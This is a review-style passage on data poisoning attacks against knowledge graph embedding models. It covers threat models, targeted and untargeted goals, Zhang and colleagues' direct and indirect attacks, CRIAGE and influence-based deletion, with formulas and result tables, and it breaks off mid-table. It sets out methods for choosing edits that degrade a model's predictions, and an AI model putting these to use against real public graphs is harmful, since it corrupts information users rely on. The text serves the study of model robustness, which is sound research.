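# Untargeted and targeted adversarial attacks on knowledge graph embedding models

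## Knowledge graph embeddings and the two kinds of attack

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (James Cameron, direct, Titanic). Search engines, question-answering systems and recommenders use knowledge graphs such as DBpedia, Wikidata and Freebase. Freebase has over 30 million entities and 1,345 types of relation, according to *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019). Even graphs this large are incomplete, and a knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model helps to fill the gaps. It learns a vector for every entity and every relation from the stored triples, then uses those vectors to compute how plausible any other triple is.

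Many of these graphs accept public contributions, so false triples can get in by mistake or on purpose. Anyone who can add or remove training triples can influence the model's later predictions. Zhang and colleagues were the first to study the extent of this influence. Their attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wants to lower or raise the plausibility of a particular fact. Most later work kept that goal. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed the task of untargeted attack, in which the attacker tries to make the model's predictions worse in general without knowing which facts the model will be tested on.

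### Scores and training

Every KGE model has a scoring function f(h, r, t), which turns the vectors of a head, a relation and a tail into one number. A higher number means a more plausible triple. TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, is the usual example. It treats a relation as a movement through the vector space: whoever starts at the head and adds the relation vector should arrive at the tail. The score is

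f(h, r, t) = −||h + r − t||

The score is the negative of the distance between h + r and t, so a shorter distance gives a higher score. Suppose the vector for James Cameron is (1, 0), the vector for "direct" is (0, 2) and the vector for Titanic is (1, 2). Then h + r equals the vector for Titanic and the score is 0, the highest possible value. A film at (3, 1) is √5 away from h + r and scores about −2.24. Real models use the same arithmetic with many more dimensions.

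DistMult multiplies the three vectors element by element and adds up the products, and ComplEx does much the same with complex numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) classifies TransE as additive and DistMult, ComplEx and the convolutional model ConvE as multiplicative. An attack that exploits the algebra of one family may do little against the other.

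A knowledge graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true, so training needs counterexamples from elsewhere. The common technique takes a stored triple and swaps its head or its tail for another entity. (James Cameron, direct, Titanic) might yield (James Cameron, direct, Casablanca). Such triples are negative samples. For a stored triple x with negative samples x′, the loss is

L(x, θ) = ℓ(x, θ) + Σ ℓ(x′, θ)

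where θ stands for all the vectors and any other parameters of the model, and ℓ penalises low scores for stored triples and high scores for negative ones. Training searches for the θ that makes the sum of L over the whole graph as small as possible. Some schemes use all entities at once instead of a sample. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, train on pairs of head and relation, each with one label per entity. For (Einstein, bornIn) the label is 1 at Ulm and 0 everywhere else.

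Training lowers the scores of negative samples without checking that they are false, so it may lower the score of a true fact that is missing from the graph. An attacker can add a false triple, which makes training adjust the vectors to raise that triple's score, or delete a true triple, which removes the adjustment for that triple. The deleted triple may also be used as a negative sample if the sampler draws from all triples absent from the graph, as *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* by Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo defines the procedure.

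### Link prediction, MRR and Hits@k

Link prediction means filling the gap in an incomplete triple, either (h, r, ?) or (?, r, t). To test a model, researchers hold some true triples back from training. For each of these, they replace the tail with each entity in the graph in turn, score the resulting triples and sort them from highest score to lowest. The rank of the correct entity is its position in that list. They then repeat the procedure for the head. Each list has as many entries as the graph has entities, which is 40,943 for WN18RR, a benchmark drawn from the English lexical database WordNet, and 14,541 for FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase.

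A query can have more than one right answer. A model that ranks Avatar above Titanic among the films James Cameron directed has made no mistake, but Titanic's rank gets worse. Evaluators therefore filter out every competing candidate that forms a known triple in the training, validation or test data before they compute the rank.

Two numbers then summarise the ranks. For n queries with ranks rank₁ to rankₙ,

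MRR = (1/n) · (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rankₙ)

and Hits@k is the share of the n queries in which the correct entity ranks k or better. Both lie between 0 and 1, though some papers print them as percentages. For a sense of scale, Zhao and colleagues measured an MRR of about 0.29 and a Hits@10 of 0.48 for TransE on the unedited FB15k-237.

MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a query's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from rank 100 to rank 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. Hits@10 changes only when an answer enters or leaves the top ten. Both metrics are averages, so individual answers can change considerably while the overall score stays steady. *Link Prediction or Perdition*, a stability analysis of several KGE models, reports that changing the random seed is enough to make models with high overall performance give divergent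 predictions for individual triples.

### Editing the training graph

Zhang and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the data a model learns from, from evasion, in which the attacker feeds a doctored input to a trained model. Most attacks on KGE models are poisoning attacks, partly because a query such as (James Cameron, direct, ?) consists of two names, which an attacker can't adjust by a small amount at test time.

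The attacker has two elementary moves, adversarial addition and adversarial deletion. Replacing one component of a stored triple takes one deletion and one addition, and it keeps the size of the graph constant. These edits take effect only when somebody trains on the graph again, which is reasonable to expect for a public graph. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, describes graphs that editors update continuously and that operators retrain their link-prediction models on from time to time, so an attacker only has to slip the edits into a later update.

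Experiments imitate this in a fixed sequence, which Bhardwaj and colleagues follow in their instance-attribution paper. They train a victim model on the original graph and record its ranks, then compute the adversarial edits and apply them. Next, they train a new model on the edited graph with the same hyperparameters and compare the ranks. A new random seed alone shifts some predictions, so part of any change in a single fact's rank may not come from the edits. This is one reason to compare an attack with a random baseline, which makes the same number of edits at random.

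An attacker cannot test every possible edit this way, because each test requires a full training run. There are also far more candidates for addition than for deletion. For one entity in FB15k-237, an attacker can combine 237 relations with 14,541 partners to form about 3.4 million triples, and around 50 billion triples are possible across the whole graph. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* that candidates for deletion near a given fact number in the thousands at most. Most published attacks guess, without retraining, which few edits will matter.

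### Four choices that make up a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can see and do. For KGE models, it specifies four things: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the test facts, access to the model and perturbation budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides threats similarly for machine learning in general. According to the OECD, it treats the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of the learning process as separate dimensions.

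A targeted attack aims to change the plausibility scores a model gives particular facts, while an untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy overall. A targeted attacker may want to lower a fact's score or raise it. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate lowering with a fraud detection graph that links people and bank accounts. The model correctly infers that Sam has ties to Joe, and Sam wants to prevent that inference. An attacker might instead raise a score to promote a product in a recommender system. Kapoor and colleagues compare untargeted attacks to denial-of-service attacks. In their example, someone degrades the chatbots on government websites to cause disorder and does not care which answers are wrong.

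The two kinds of attacker also differ in what they know about the test facts. A targeted attacker knows the facts of interest by definition, while an untargeted attacker knows none of the test triples. Zhao and colleagues see this as an advantage of the untargeted setting. They argue that targeted attacks are impractical because, in an online recommender, nobody knows at training time which user-item pairs the system will later have to judge. This objection applies to an attacker who wants to do general damage and is given the test set to do it, but much less to Sam, who knows exactly which triple is the problem and needs no information about any other.

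Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the parameters and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker can submit a triple and see its plausibility score, as a public prediction interface might allow. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the graph. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model can still train a surrogate on the same public data and study it. In this literature, even white-box access is read-only. Bhardwaj and colleagues let their attacker read the learned vectors but not alter them, so the attacker can influence the model only through the training triples.

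The perturbation budget limits the number of edits, and papers set it on very different scales. Zhang and colleagues allow a fixed number of edits per target fact. Bhardwaj and colleagues, in the instance-attribution study, allow exactly one per target, which must involve the target's head or tail entity. Zhao and colleagues allow between 5 and 25 per cent of the training graph. At 10 per cent, that is about 27,200 of the 272,115 training triples in FB15k-237 and about 8,700 in WN18RR. Memariani and colleagues, in the paper on confidence scores, prefer small shares, arguing that fact-validation or noise-detection tools would flag large ones. They also forbid new entities and relations. Restrictions like these should be stated along with the size of the budget.

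These choices are independent in principle, and published attacks combine them in different ways. Memariani and colleagues list targeted attacks that need no access to the model's internals, while their own attack is untargeted and uses the model's scores. But several influential papers paired the targeted goal with white-box access and a few edits, and Zhao and colleagues changed the goal, the access and the size of the budget together, so when results for targeted and untargeted attacks differ, the goal is only one possible reason.

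### Both attacks as optimisation problems

Let G be the original training graph, D the set of triples that the attacker deletes from it, and A the set that the attacker adds. The edited graph is

G′ = (G \ D) ∪ A, with |A| + |D| ≤ b

where b is the budget. Training on G′ produces parameters θ(G′). These are the parameters that minimise the training loss on the edited graph, so they depend on the edits only by way of a whole training run.

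The targeted attacker has a set Z of target facts. To lower them, the attacker solves

minimise over A and D: Σ f(z; θ(G′)), summed over all z in Z

and to raise them, the attacker maximises the same sum. The original definition by Zhang and colleagues covers one target at a time. The target fact is absent from the training set, and the attacker has M edits with which to make its score as low as possible. What a user sees, however, is the rank and not the score, and a rank is relative. If the target's score drops by 1 and the scores of all rival candidates drop by 1 as well, nothing has happened. Conversely, an attacker can push a fact down without touching its score at all, by lifting its rivals.

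For the untargeted attacker, let T be the set of test triples and m an accuracy measure such as MRR. The problem is

minimise over A and D: m(θ(G′); T), where the choice of A and D may not depend on T

Zhao and colleagues state it with a fixed number δ of additions or deletions, and they ask for the greatest possible reduction over a given set of KGE methods, not over a single one. Memariani and colleagues write the same objective as a drop in performance,

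Δm = m(θ(G); T) − m(θ(G′); T)

and count an attack as noticeable when Δm exceeds a threshold set beforehand, in absolute terms or as a fraction of the original value.

Both problems involve an awkward search over discrete edits with a training run nested inside it, but they differ in what the attacker can calculate. Given white-box access, a targeted attacker can compute the current score of z, differentiate it and look for the training triples that support it. An untargeted attacker cannot evaluate the objective because T is hidden. The attacker must instead use a proxy computed from the training graph or from the model's scores for training triples, in the hope that damage to the proxy carries over to T. Zhao and colleagues use logical rules that they extract from the graph, and Memariani and colleagues use plausibility scores. An untargeted attack can therefore do great harm to its proxy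 but little to the predictions on T, a kind of failure that cannot occur in a targeted attack on a visible fact.

If the attacker could see T and set Z equal to T, the two problems would be the same except for the difference between scores and ranks. The secrecy of the test facts is therefore part of the definition of the untargeted attack, not just a practical handicap.

### Names for the attacks, and the different usage in image classification

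"Untargeted" and "non-targeted" mean the same thing in this field. Memariani and colleagues use both words in their paper on confidence scores, even for the same earlier attacks, and use "non-targeted" in the title of their earlier paper, *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025). A third label, "non-adversarial", is more confusing because it has been used in two senses. Kapoor and colleagues used it in 2024 for random perturbations that an attacker makes without targeting a particular fact, then replaced it with "non-targeted" in the title of the published version, *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (2025). Sharma and colleagues reserve "non-adversarial" for accidental noise, which is the more natural reading of the word.

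The terms "targeted" and "untargeted" have a different meaning in image classification. There the attacker starts from a picture x with correct class y and looks for a slightly altered picture x′. In a targeted attack, as *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) defines it, the classifier has to output one particular wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. In an untargeted attack, any class other than y will do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes the same distinction. The terms describe the output the attacker wants, and in both kinds of attack the attacker has already chosen the picture.

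In work on KGE models, "targeted" and "untargeted" describe the facts under attack. An attack that pushes one chosen fact down the ranking is targeted, even if the attacker does not mind which entity takes its place. Image researchers would call the equivalent attack untargeted. The counterpart of a targeted image attack would require the attacker to choose which wrong entity should rank first. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, traces the confusion to whether the attack aims at a particular input or a particular output. The survey also mentions two image attacks that are closer to link prediction. One pushes the correct label out of the top k, much as an attack on Hits@k would. The other uses a single small perturbation to fool a network on all natural images, and is probably the closest equivalent of an untargeted attack on a KGE model because it also works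 without a chosen input.

In image classification, a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, since forcing a chosen wrong class causes a misclassification. A classifier that withstands every untargeted attack on a picture, within some limit on the size of the alteration, therefore also withstands every targeted attack within that limit. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) accordingly treats robustness towards a single target label as the more relaxed condition. The same inference doesn't hold under the KGE definitions, because a model may keep its overall accuracy under attack and still stop predicting the one fact the attacker targeted.

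Attack methods for image classifiers do not carry over easily to KGE models either. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. First, an attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the model's response, whereas replacing an entity in a triple produces a different statement. Second, a classifier's label either changes or does not, whereas the effect on a KGE model depends on how the score of a correct triple moves relative to the scores of many competitors.

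### Five test facts under each attack

Because MRR is an average, it can hide how an attack's damage is spread across facts. Suppose five test facts, with one query each, have correct answers ranked 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. The reciprocals are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.05, so the MRR is 0.41. If one attacker pushes only the first fact from rank 1 to rank 20, the sum falls to 1.10 and the MRR to 0.22. If another attacker instead doubles every rank, the sum falls to 1.025 and the MRR to 0.205.

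| | Before | First fact pushed to rank 20 | Every rank doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 | 20, 2, 4, 5, 10 | 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 |
| MRR | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.205 |
| Hits@1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits@3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hits@10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Facts that lost ground | – | 1 | 5 |

The two attacks have identical Hits@1, Hits@3 and Hits@10, and their MRR values differ by 0.015, but they do quite different damage. In the middle column, four of the five users notice nothing, and the fifth can no longer find an answer that used to rank first. In the right-hand column, every answer ranks lower, but four of the five are still in the top ten, and the one that dropped out was barely in it before. If the first fact was the link between Sam and Joe, Sam would want the attack in the middle column. The other attack would be of little use to Sam because it still leaves that link in second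 place.

In a test set of only five facts, one target can halve the MRR. Real test sets are much larger, with 3,134 triples in WN18RR and 20,466 in FB15k-237. If a targeted attack moved 100 test facts from the first rank to the bottom of the list and changed nothing else, the MRR over the full test set would fall by at most 0.032 on WN18RR and 0.005 on FB15k-237, even though the attack had fully succeeded on every target. Studies of targeted attacks, such as those of Bhardwaj and colleagues, therefore compute MRR over the target facts alone, and the result is not comparable with an MRR over the whole test set.

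## The first attack on chosen facts, 2019

Zhang and colleagues first posted their paper in April 2019 and presented it later that year at IJCAI, an AI conference. They call it the first study of how vulnerable KGE models are, although CRIAGE, an attack on multiplicative models by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, came out the same year. They argue that older attacks on graphs were of little help because they assume a single type of node or link.

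For each target fact, the attacker can make M edits, either additions or deletions. Choosing them requires access to the learned vectors and the scoring function. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same threat model in their instance-attribution study and class it as white-box for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues derive formulas only for degrading a target fact, but reversing the sign of one vector gives the formulas for promoting one. Their experiments only degrade targets, all of them true facts from the test set. An attacker promoting a false fact into the top ten would have to lift it past thousands of rival candidates, and the experiments don't show how many edits that would take.

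### The direct attack

The direct attack edits facts about an entity in the target, not facts about the relation, because a relation occurs in too many facts for a few edits to matter. In FB15k, one of the two benchmarks in the experiments, the average relation appears in about 360 training triples and the average entity in about 65. In WN18, the other benchmark, the averages are about 7,900 for relations and 7 for entities.

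Let (h, r, t) be the target, and suppose the attacker works on the head. The attacker first calculates which way the head's vector would have to move for the target's score to fall fastest:

ε* = −α · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

Here ∂f/∂h is the gradient of the target's score with respect to the head's vector, α is a step size and ε* is the desired shift. For TransE, the gradient has length 1 and points from h + r towards t, so the shift has length α and points directly away from t.

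In the earlier vectors, James Cameron is at (1, 0) and "direct" is at (0, 2), so h + r is (1, 2). If the target is (James Cameron, direct, Avatar) and Avatar is at (1, 1), the score is −1. With α set to 1 for simplicity, ε* is (0, 1). This would move the head to (1, 1) and h + r to (1, 3), lowering the score to −2.

The attacker cannot move the vector by hand and has to find edits that make retraining move it. Zhang and colleagues therefore give every candidate edit a "perturbation benefit score". The candidates for deletion are the stored triples (h, rᵢ, tᵢ) with the same head, and the score is

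η⁻ = f(h, rᵢ, tᵢ) − λ₁ · f(h + ε*, rᵢ, tᵢ)

where λ₁ is a weight. The first term favours deleting triples that the model finds plausible, on the reasoning that these contributed most to the head's present vector. The second term protects triples that would be plausible after the shift, because training on them helps to move the head the right way. Suppose (James Cameron, bornIn, Kapuskasing) scores 0 now and would score −1 after the shift, while (James Cameron, livesIn, New Zealand) scores −1 now and would score 0. With λ₁ = 1, the benefits of deletion are 1 and −1, so the attacker deletes the birthplace and keeps the residence.

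For an addition, the attacker can pair the head with any relation rⱼ and any tail tⱼ, which gives about 20 million candidates per head in FB15k. Zhang and colleagues score a random sample of them:

η⁺ = λ₂ · f(h + ε*, rⱼ, tⱼ) − λ₃ · f(h, rⱼ, tⱼ)

with λ₂ and λ₃ as weights. This score is high for a triple that fits the head badly where it is and better where the attacker wants it. The attacker carries out the M edits with the highest scores. A preprint of the same work, *Towards Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), has η⁺ = −f(h + ε*, rⱼ, tⱼ) instead, which would select triples that are implausible after the shift, the opposite of what its own explanation calls for. Neither version gives values for the weights.

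The attack is fast because it chooses its edits without retraining the model. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing the edits for one target took 0.13 seconds for deletions and 3.36 seconds for additions. The benefit scores are only a guess about what training will do, because they consider the shift of one vector in isolation, while retraining changes all the vectors. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the heads moved as intended.

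A lower score does not guarantee a worse rank either. In the query (?, r, t), the shift affects only one candidate, the target's head, so a large enough fall in its score worsens its rank. In (h, r, ?), the shift changes the score of every candidate tail, and the scores of candidates close to t fall along with t's.

### The indirect attack

A defender who doubts a fact can find a direct attack's edits by inspecting the other facts about its two entities. The indirect attack leaves those facts unchanged and edits facts about a proxy entity K steps away in the graph. During training, the change in the proxy's vector shifts its neighbours' vectors, then the vectors of their neighbours, and eventually the vector of the target's head entity.

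The attacker computes ε* as before and works outwards from the head. For a neighbour e₁, linked to the head by relation r₁, the desired shift is

ε₁* = the ε that maximises f(h + ε*, r₁, e₁ + ε) − f(h, r₁, e₁ + ε), subject to ||ε|| = α

In words, the neighbour should move so that the fact linking it to the head fits the head's desired position better than its present one. The attacker repeats the calculation from e₁ to the next entity on the path until it reaches the proxy, then scores edits around the proxy with η⁻ or η⁺. The final score includes a penalty for paths that transmit influence poorly:

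ψ = η − λ · log(n_avg + n_max)

Here λ is a weight, n_avg is the average number of facts per entity among the entities that the influence has to pass through, and n_max is the largest number for any one of them. An entity with many facts hardly moves when one neighbour does, so a single such entity can block a path. The conference paper gives K = 1 for its experiments, but at that value the sum used for the average in the printed formula has no terms, so it is unclear what penalty was actually used.

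Zhang and colleagues argue that each further step multiplies the facts a defender must check, and that a defender who finds the false facts still cannot tell which prediction they were meant to change. At K = 1, how much this protects the attacker depends heavily on the graph. Based on the average number of facts per entity, a defender checking everything about an entity's neighbours would have to read roughly 50 facts in WN18 and 4,200 in FB15k.

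They did not test either attack against a detector. In *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021) criticise the earlier attacks for ignoring the risk of exposure, arguing that an attack is worth little if someone is likely to catch it.

### The experiment on FB15k and WN18

Zhang and colleagues attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL. TransR is a variant of TransE that projects entities into a separate space for each relation, and RESCAL is an early multiplicative model that uses a full matrix for each relation. They drew 100 target facts at random from each test set, inserted the edits for all targets at once and compared each attack with random edits of the same kind. The number of edits per target varied:

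| Edits per target | FB15k | WN18 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | 4 | 1 |
| Direct addition | 8 | 6 |
| Indirect deletion | 20 | 5 |
| Indirect addition | 60 | 20 |

Even the largest of these budgets, 20 indirect additions for each of 100 targets on WN18, is only about 1.4 per cent of the training graph, and the direct deletions on WN18 are 0.07 per cent.

The results of the direct attack follow, with MRR before the slash and Hits@10 after it.

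| | Unedited | Random deletion | Direct deletion | Random addition | Direct addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.42 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.23 / 0.42 | 0.21 / 0.41 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.39 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.53 |
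| WN18, TransR | 0.44 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.24 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.22 / 0.51 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.57 |

The attack was by far most effective when deleting facts from WN18. One well-chosen deletion per target removed most of the correct answers from the top ten, while a random deletion changed little. On FB15k, four deletions per target lowered MRR by only 0.06 or 0.07. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of facts per entity, since removing one fact matters more when the model has few others to learn from. When they varied the number of edits allowed for TransE on WN18, the first few caused most of the drop in performance.

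The evidence for additions is weaker. On WN18, random additions lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.30, half the drop from the chosen additions. On FB15k, chosen and random additions left TransE with the same MRR.

The indirect attack used several times as many edits for a much smaller effect:

| | Unedited | Indirect deletion | Random indirect deletion | Indirect addition | Random indirect addition |
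|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.47 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.21 / 0.48 | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.51 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.19 / 0.40 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.42 / 0.71 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 / 0.73 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.73 |
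| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 / 0.72 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.69 |

Random indirect deletions raised the MRR of TransE on WN18 by 0.05, more than the chosen deletions lowered it. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so the size of the indirect effect is uncertain. The effect does appear to exist, because in all twelve comparisons the targets scored worse after the chosen edits than they did with no edits or with random ones.

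Some of the settings are also in doubt, including how far the indirect edits were from their targets and how many facts could be added directly for each target. The preprint gives K as 2 and the conference paper gives it as 1, yet their indirect results are identical. The preprint also seems to allow two direct additions per target, while the conference paper allows six on WN18, and again the WN18 results are the same.

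### A second implementation, 2021

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack to compare it with the attribution methods they were proposing, because no public code existed at the time. They kept to their budget of one edit per target and used WN18RR and FB15k-237, with vectors of mostly 200 dimensions instead of 50. They attacked only targets that the unedited model ranked first, so the MRR on the targets starts at 1.00, and the size of a drop is not comparable with the 2019 figures.

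Direct deletion worked against TransE. On WN18RR it lowered the MRR to 0.54, compared with 0.82 for a random deletion near the target, but only 15 test facts met the condition for that model. On FB15k-237, with 100 targets, the MRR was 0.62 after direct deletion and 0.71 after random deletion. For DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, the attack did no better than random deletion. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a benefit score built from a difference suits additive models better. That explanation doesn't fit well with the 2019 results, in which the attack affected the multiplicative RESCAL most. But the two experiments differ in many respects, including the unreported weights, so each result could hold in its own setting.

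In Bhardwaj and colleagues' paper on inference patterns, direct addition performed about as well as random addition on all four models, except on TransE with WN18RR, where it did worse. They object that the method depends on how many candidates the attacker samples, a number the 2019 paper does not report. But their own test with 5 and 20 per cent of the candidates gives little support to this as an explanation for the weak results. The larger sample changed MRR by at most 0.02, except for TransE on WN18RR, where MRR fell from 0.86 to 0.81.

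### Effects on facts other than the targets

Zhang and colleagues measured the attack's effect only on the 100 targets. They define MRR over "all the ground truth triples", but this phrase is unlikely to mean the whole test set, because deleting 100 of 141,442 training triples could hardly lower RESCAL's MRR from 0.41 to 0.02 there. They report no results for the other test facts, although they could have scored them with the same retrained models.

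The small number of edits suggests that the average over all facts changed little. However, the attack moves an entity's vector, which the model also uses for every other fact about that entity. In the example above, the shift that lowers Avatar's score from −1 to −2 also lowers the score of Titanic, at (1, 2), from 0 to −1, but improves the score for Cameron's residence. An attack on one fact could therefore harm some facts about the same entity and help others, while barely changing the MRR over the whole test set. To detect this, an experimenter would have to test the facts that share an entity with a target separately from the rest.

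## Finding the training facts behind a chosen prediction, 2021

A KGE model that ranks a missing fact first has learned to do so from facts in its training graph. An attacker who can identify those facts can delete them, and the prediction should fail once somebody retrains the model. The direct attack of 2019 estimated which facts mattered from the way one entity's vector ought to move. The attacks in this section estimate how much the target's score would change if a given training fact were missing. This estimate can explain a prediction to a user, and an attacker can use it to choose which facts to delete.

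The attacks differ mainly in how they estimate the answer without retraining the model for every candidate.

### CRIAGE and the effect of a single edit

In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) introduced CRIAGE, a method that uses an estimate of this kind. For a target (h, r, t), it considers only edits of the form (h′, r′, t), which share the target's tail. In a multiplicative model, the target's score is z · t, where z combines the vectors of h and r. CRIAGE assumes that an edit changes only the tail's vector.

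After retraining, the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector must be zero again. A first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient around the old vector then gives the shift that an added fact would cause:

Δt = (1 − p) · (H + p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

Here z′ combines h′ and r′, p is the probability that the model already gives the added fact, and H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the tail's vector. Adding a fact changes the target's score by z · Δt, and deleting one changes it by −z · Δt. Because of the factor 1 − p, the tail's vector moves little when the added fact is one to which the model already gives a high probability. A large H also reduces the movement. In one dimension, with z′ = 1 and p = 0.2, the tail moves by 0.19 if H is 4 and by 0.02 if H is 40.

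To check the estimate, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took ten targets on each of two small graphs and retrained the model after removing each neighbouring fact in turn. CRIAGE ranked the facts in almost the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.99.

The attacker can score every candidate deletion, but there may be 4.5 million candidate additions per target. For additions, CRIAGE therefore searches for the best vector z′ by gradient ascent, and a second neural network translates that vector back into a head and a relation. To attack (Princess Henriette, hasChild, Violante Bavaria) on DistMult, CRIAGE proposed adding (Al Jazira Club, playsFor, Violante Bavaria), although Al Jazira Club is a football club and Violante Bavaria is a princess. Most of the sample attacks link the tail to an entity and a relation of the wrong type, which a simple type check would catch.

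CRIAGE can also raise the score of the fact that ranks just behind the target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that, on most measures, this was more effective than lowering the target's score. They suggest that a false fact's score is easier to change because no existing facts support it. Their strongest variant chooses between the two methods, and they tested it on 100 facts that the model had predicted correctly by the narrowest margins. Adding one fact per target lowered DistMult's Hits@1 from 100 to 49 per cent on YAGO3-10, a graph with over a million training facts, and to 73 per cent on WN18. With random additions, it was 88 per cent on YAGO3-10 and 90 per cent on WN18.

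### Three measures of influence

Bhardwaj and colleagues took their estimates from instance attribution, a group of methods for tracing a neural network's prediction to its training examples. Each method assigns an influence score φ(z, x) to a pair of triples, where z is now the target and x is a training triple. The attacker computes φ for every training triple that shares an entity with the target and deletes the one with the highest score.

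The simplest measure is instance similarity. DistMult computes a triple's score by summing a vector of products, f(x), and the attacker uses this vector instead of the score. If a training triple's vector is similar to the predicted triple's, the model may have learned the prediction from that training triple. The attacker can compare the vectors by dot product, Euclidean distance or the cosine of the angle between them.

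The choice of similarity measure can change which fact is deleted. Suppose the target's vector is (2, 1) and two candidates for deletion have the vectors (1, 0.5) and (6, −3). The second candidate has the same DistMult score as the target, 3, but its components follow a different pattern. The dot products with the target are 2.5 and 9, so the dot product selects the second candidate merely because its vector is long. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, and the distances are about 1.1 and 5.7, so both measures select the first.

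Gradient similarity compares how triples change the model during training. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss for triple x with respect to all the model's parameters. If g(x) is similar to g(z), training on x changes the parameters in much the same way as training on the target z would. The attacker again compares the two gradients by dot product, distance or cosine.

An influence function estimates the effect of removing x on the trained parameters, and from that the effect on the target:

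φ(z, x) = g(z) · H⁻¹ g(x)

This H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to all parameters, while CRIAGE uses only those for one entity. Replacing H with the identity matrix turns the formula into the dot product of the gradients. H is too large to invert, so Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate H⁻¹g(z) from samples of the training data, which takes about one pass through the data per target. They also add a damping term, because H may otherwise have no usable inverse.

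To add a triple, the attacker finds the most influential triple in the same way but leaves it in the graph. The attacker then adds a copy of it, replacing one of its two entities with the entity least similar to the one replaced. Suppose the target is (Sam, allied_with, Joe) and the most influential triple is (Sam, deposits, Account 1), where Joe owns Account 1. The attacker adds (Sam, deposits, X), where X is the entity whose vector is least similar to Account 1's, whether or not X is a bank account. The false deposit should weaken what the model learned from the true one.

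### One edit for each of 100 targets

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested these attacks on DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE, each trained on WN18RR and FB15k-237. As in their test of the direct attack, they made one edit per target and targeted only facts that the unedited model ranked first, because their attacker wants to break correct predictions. For each model, they drew 100 targets at random from roughly 900 to 1,240 eligible facts. TransE on WN18RR was again the exception, with only 15 targets, because it ranks only about 2 per cent of answers first.

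The table shows the MRR on the targets after deletions, which was 1.00 before them. For instance similarity and gradient similarity, it shows the best of the three variants.

| | Random, near target | Direct deletion | CRIAGE | Instance similarity | Gradient similarity | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.86 | – | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
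| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.71 | – | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
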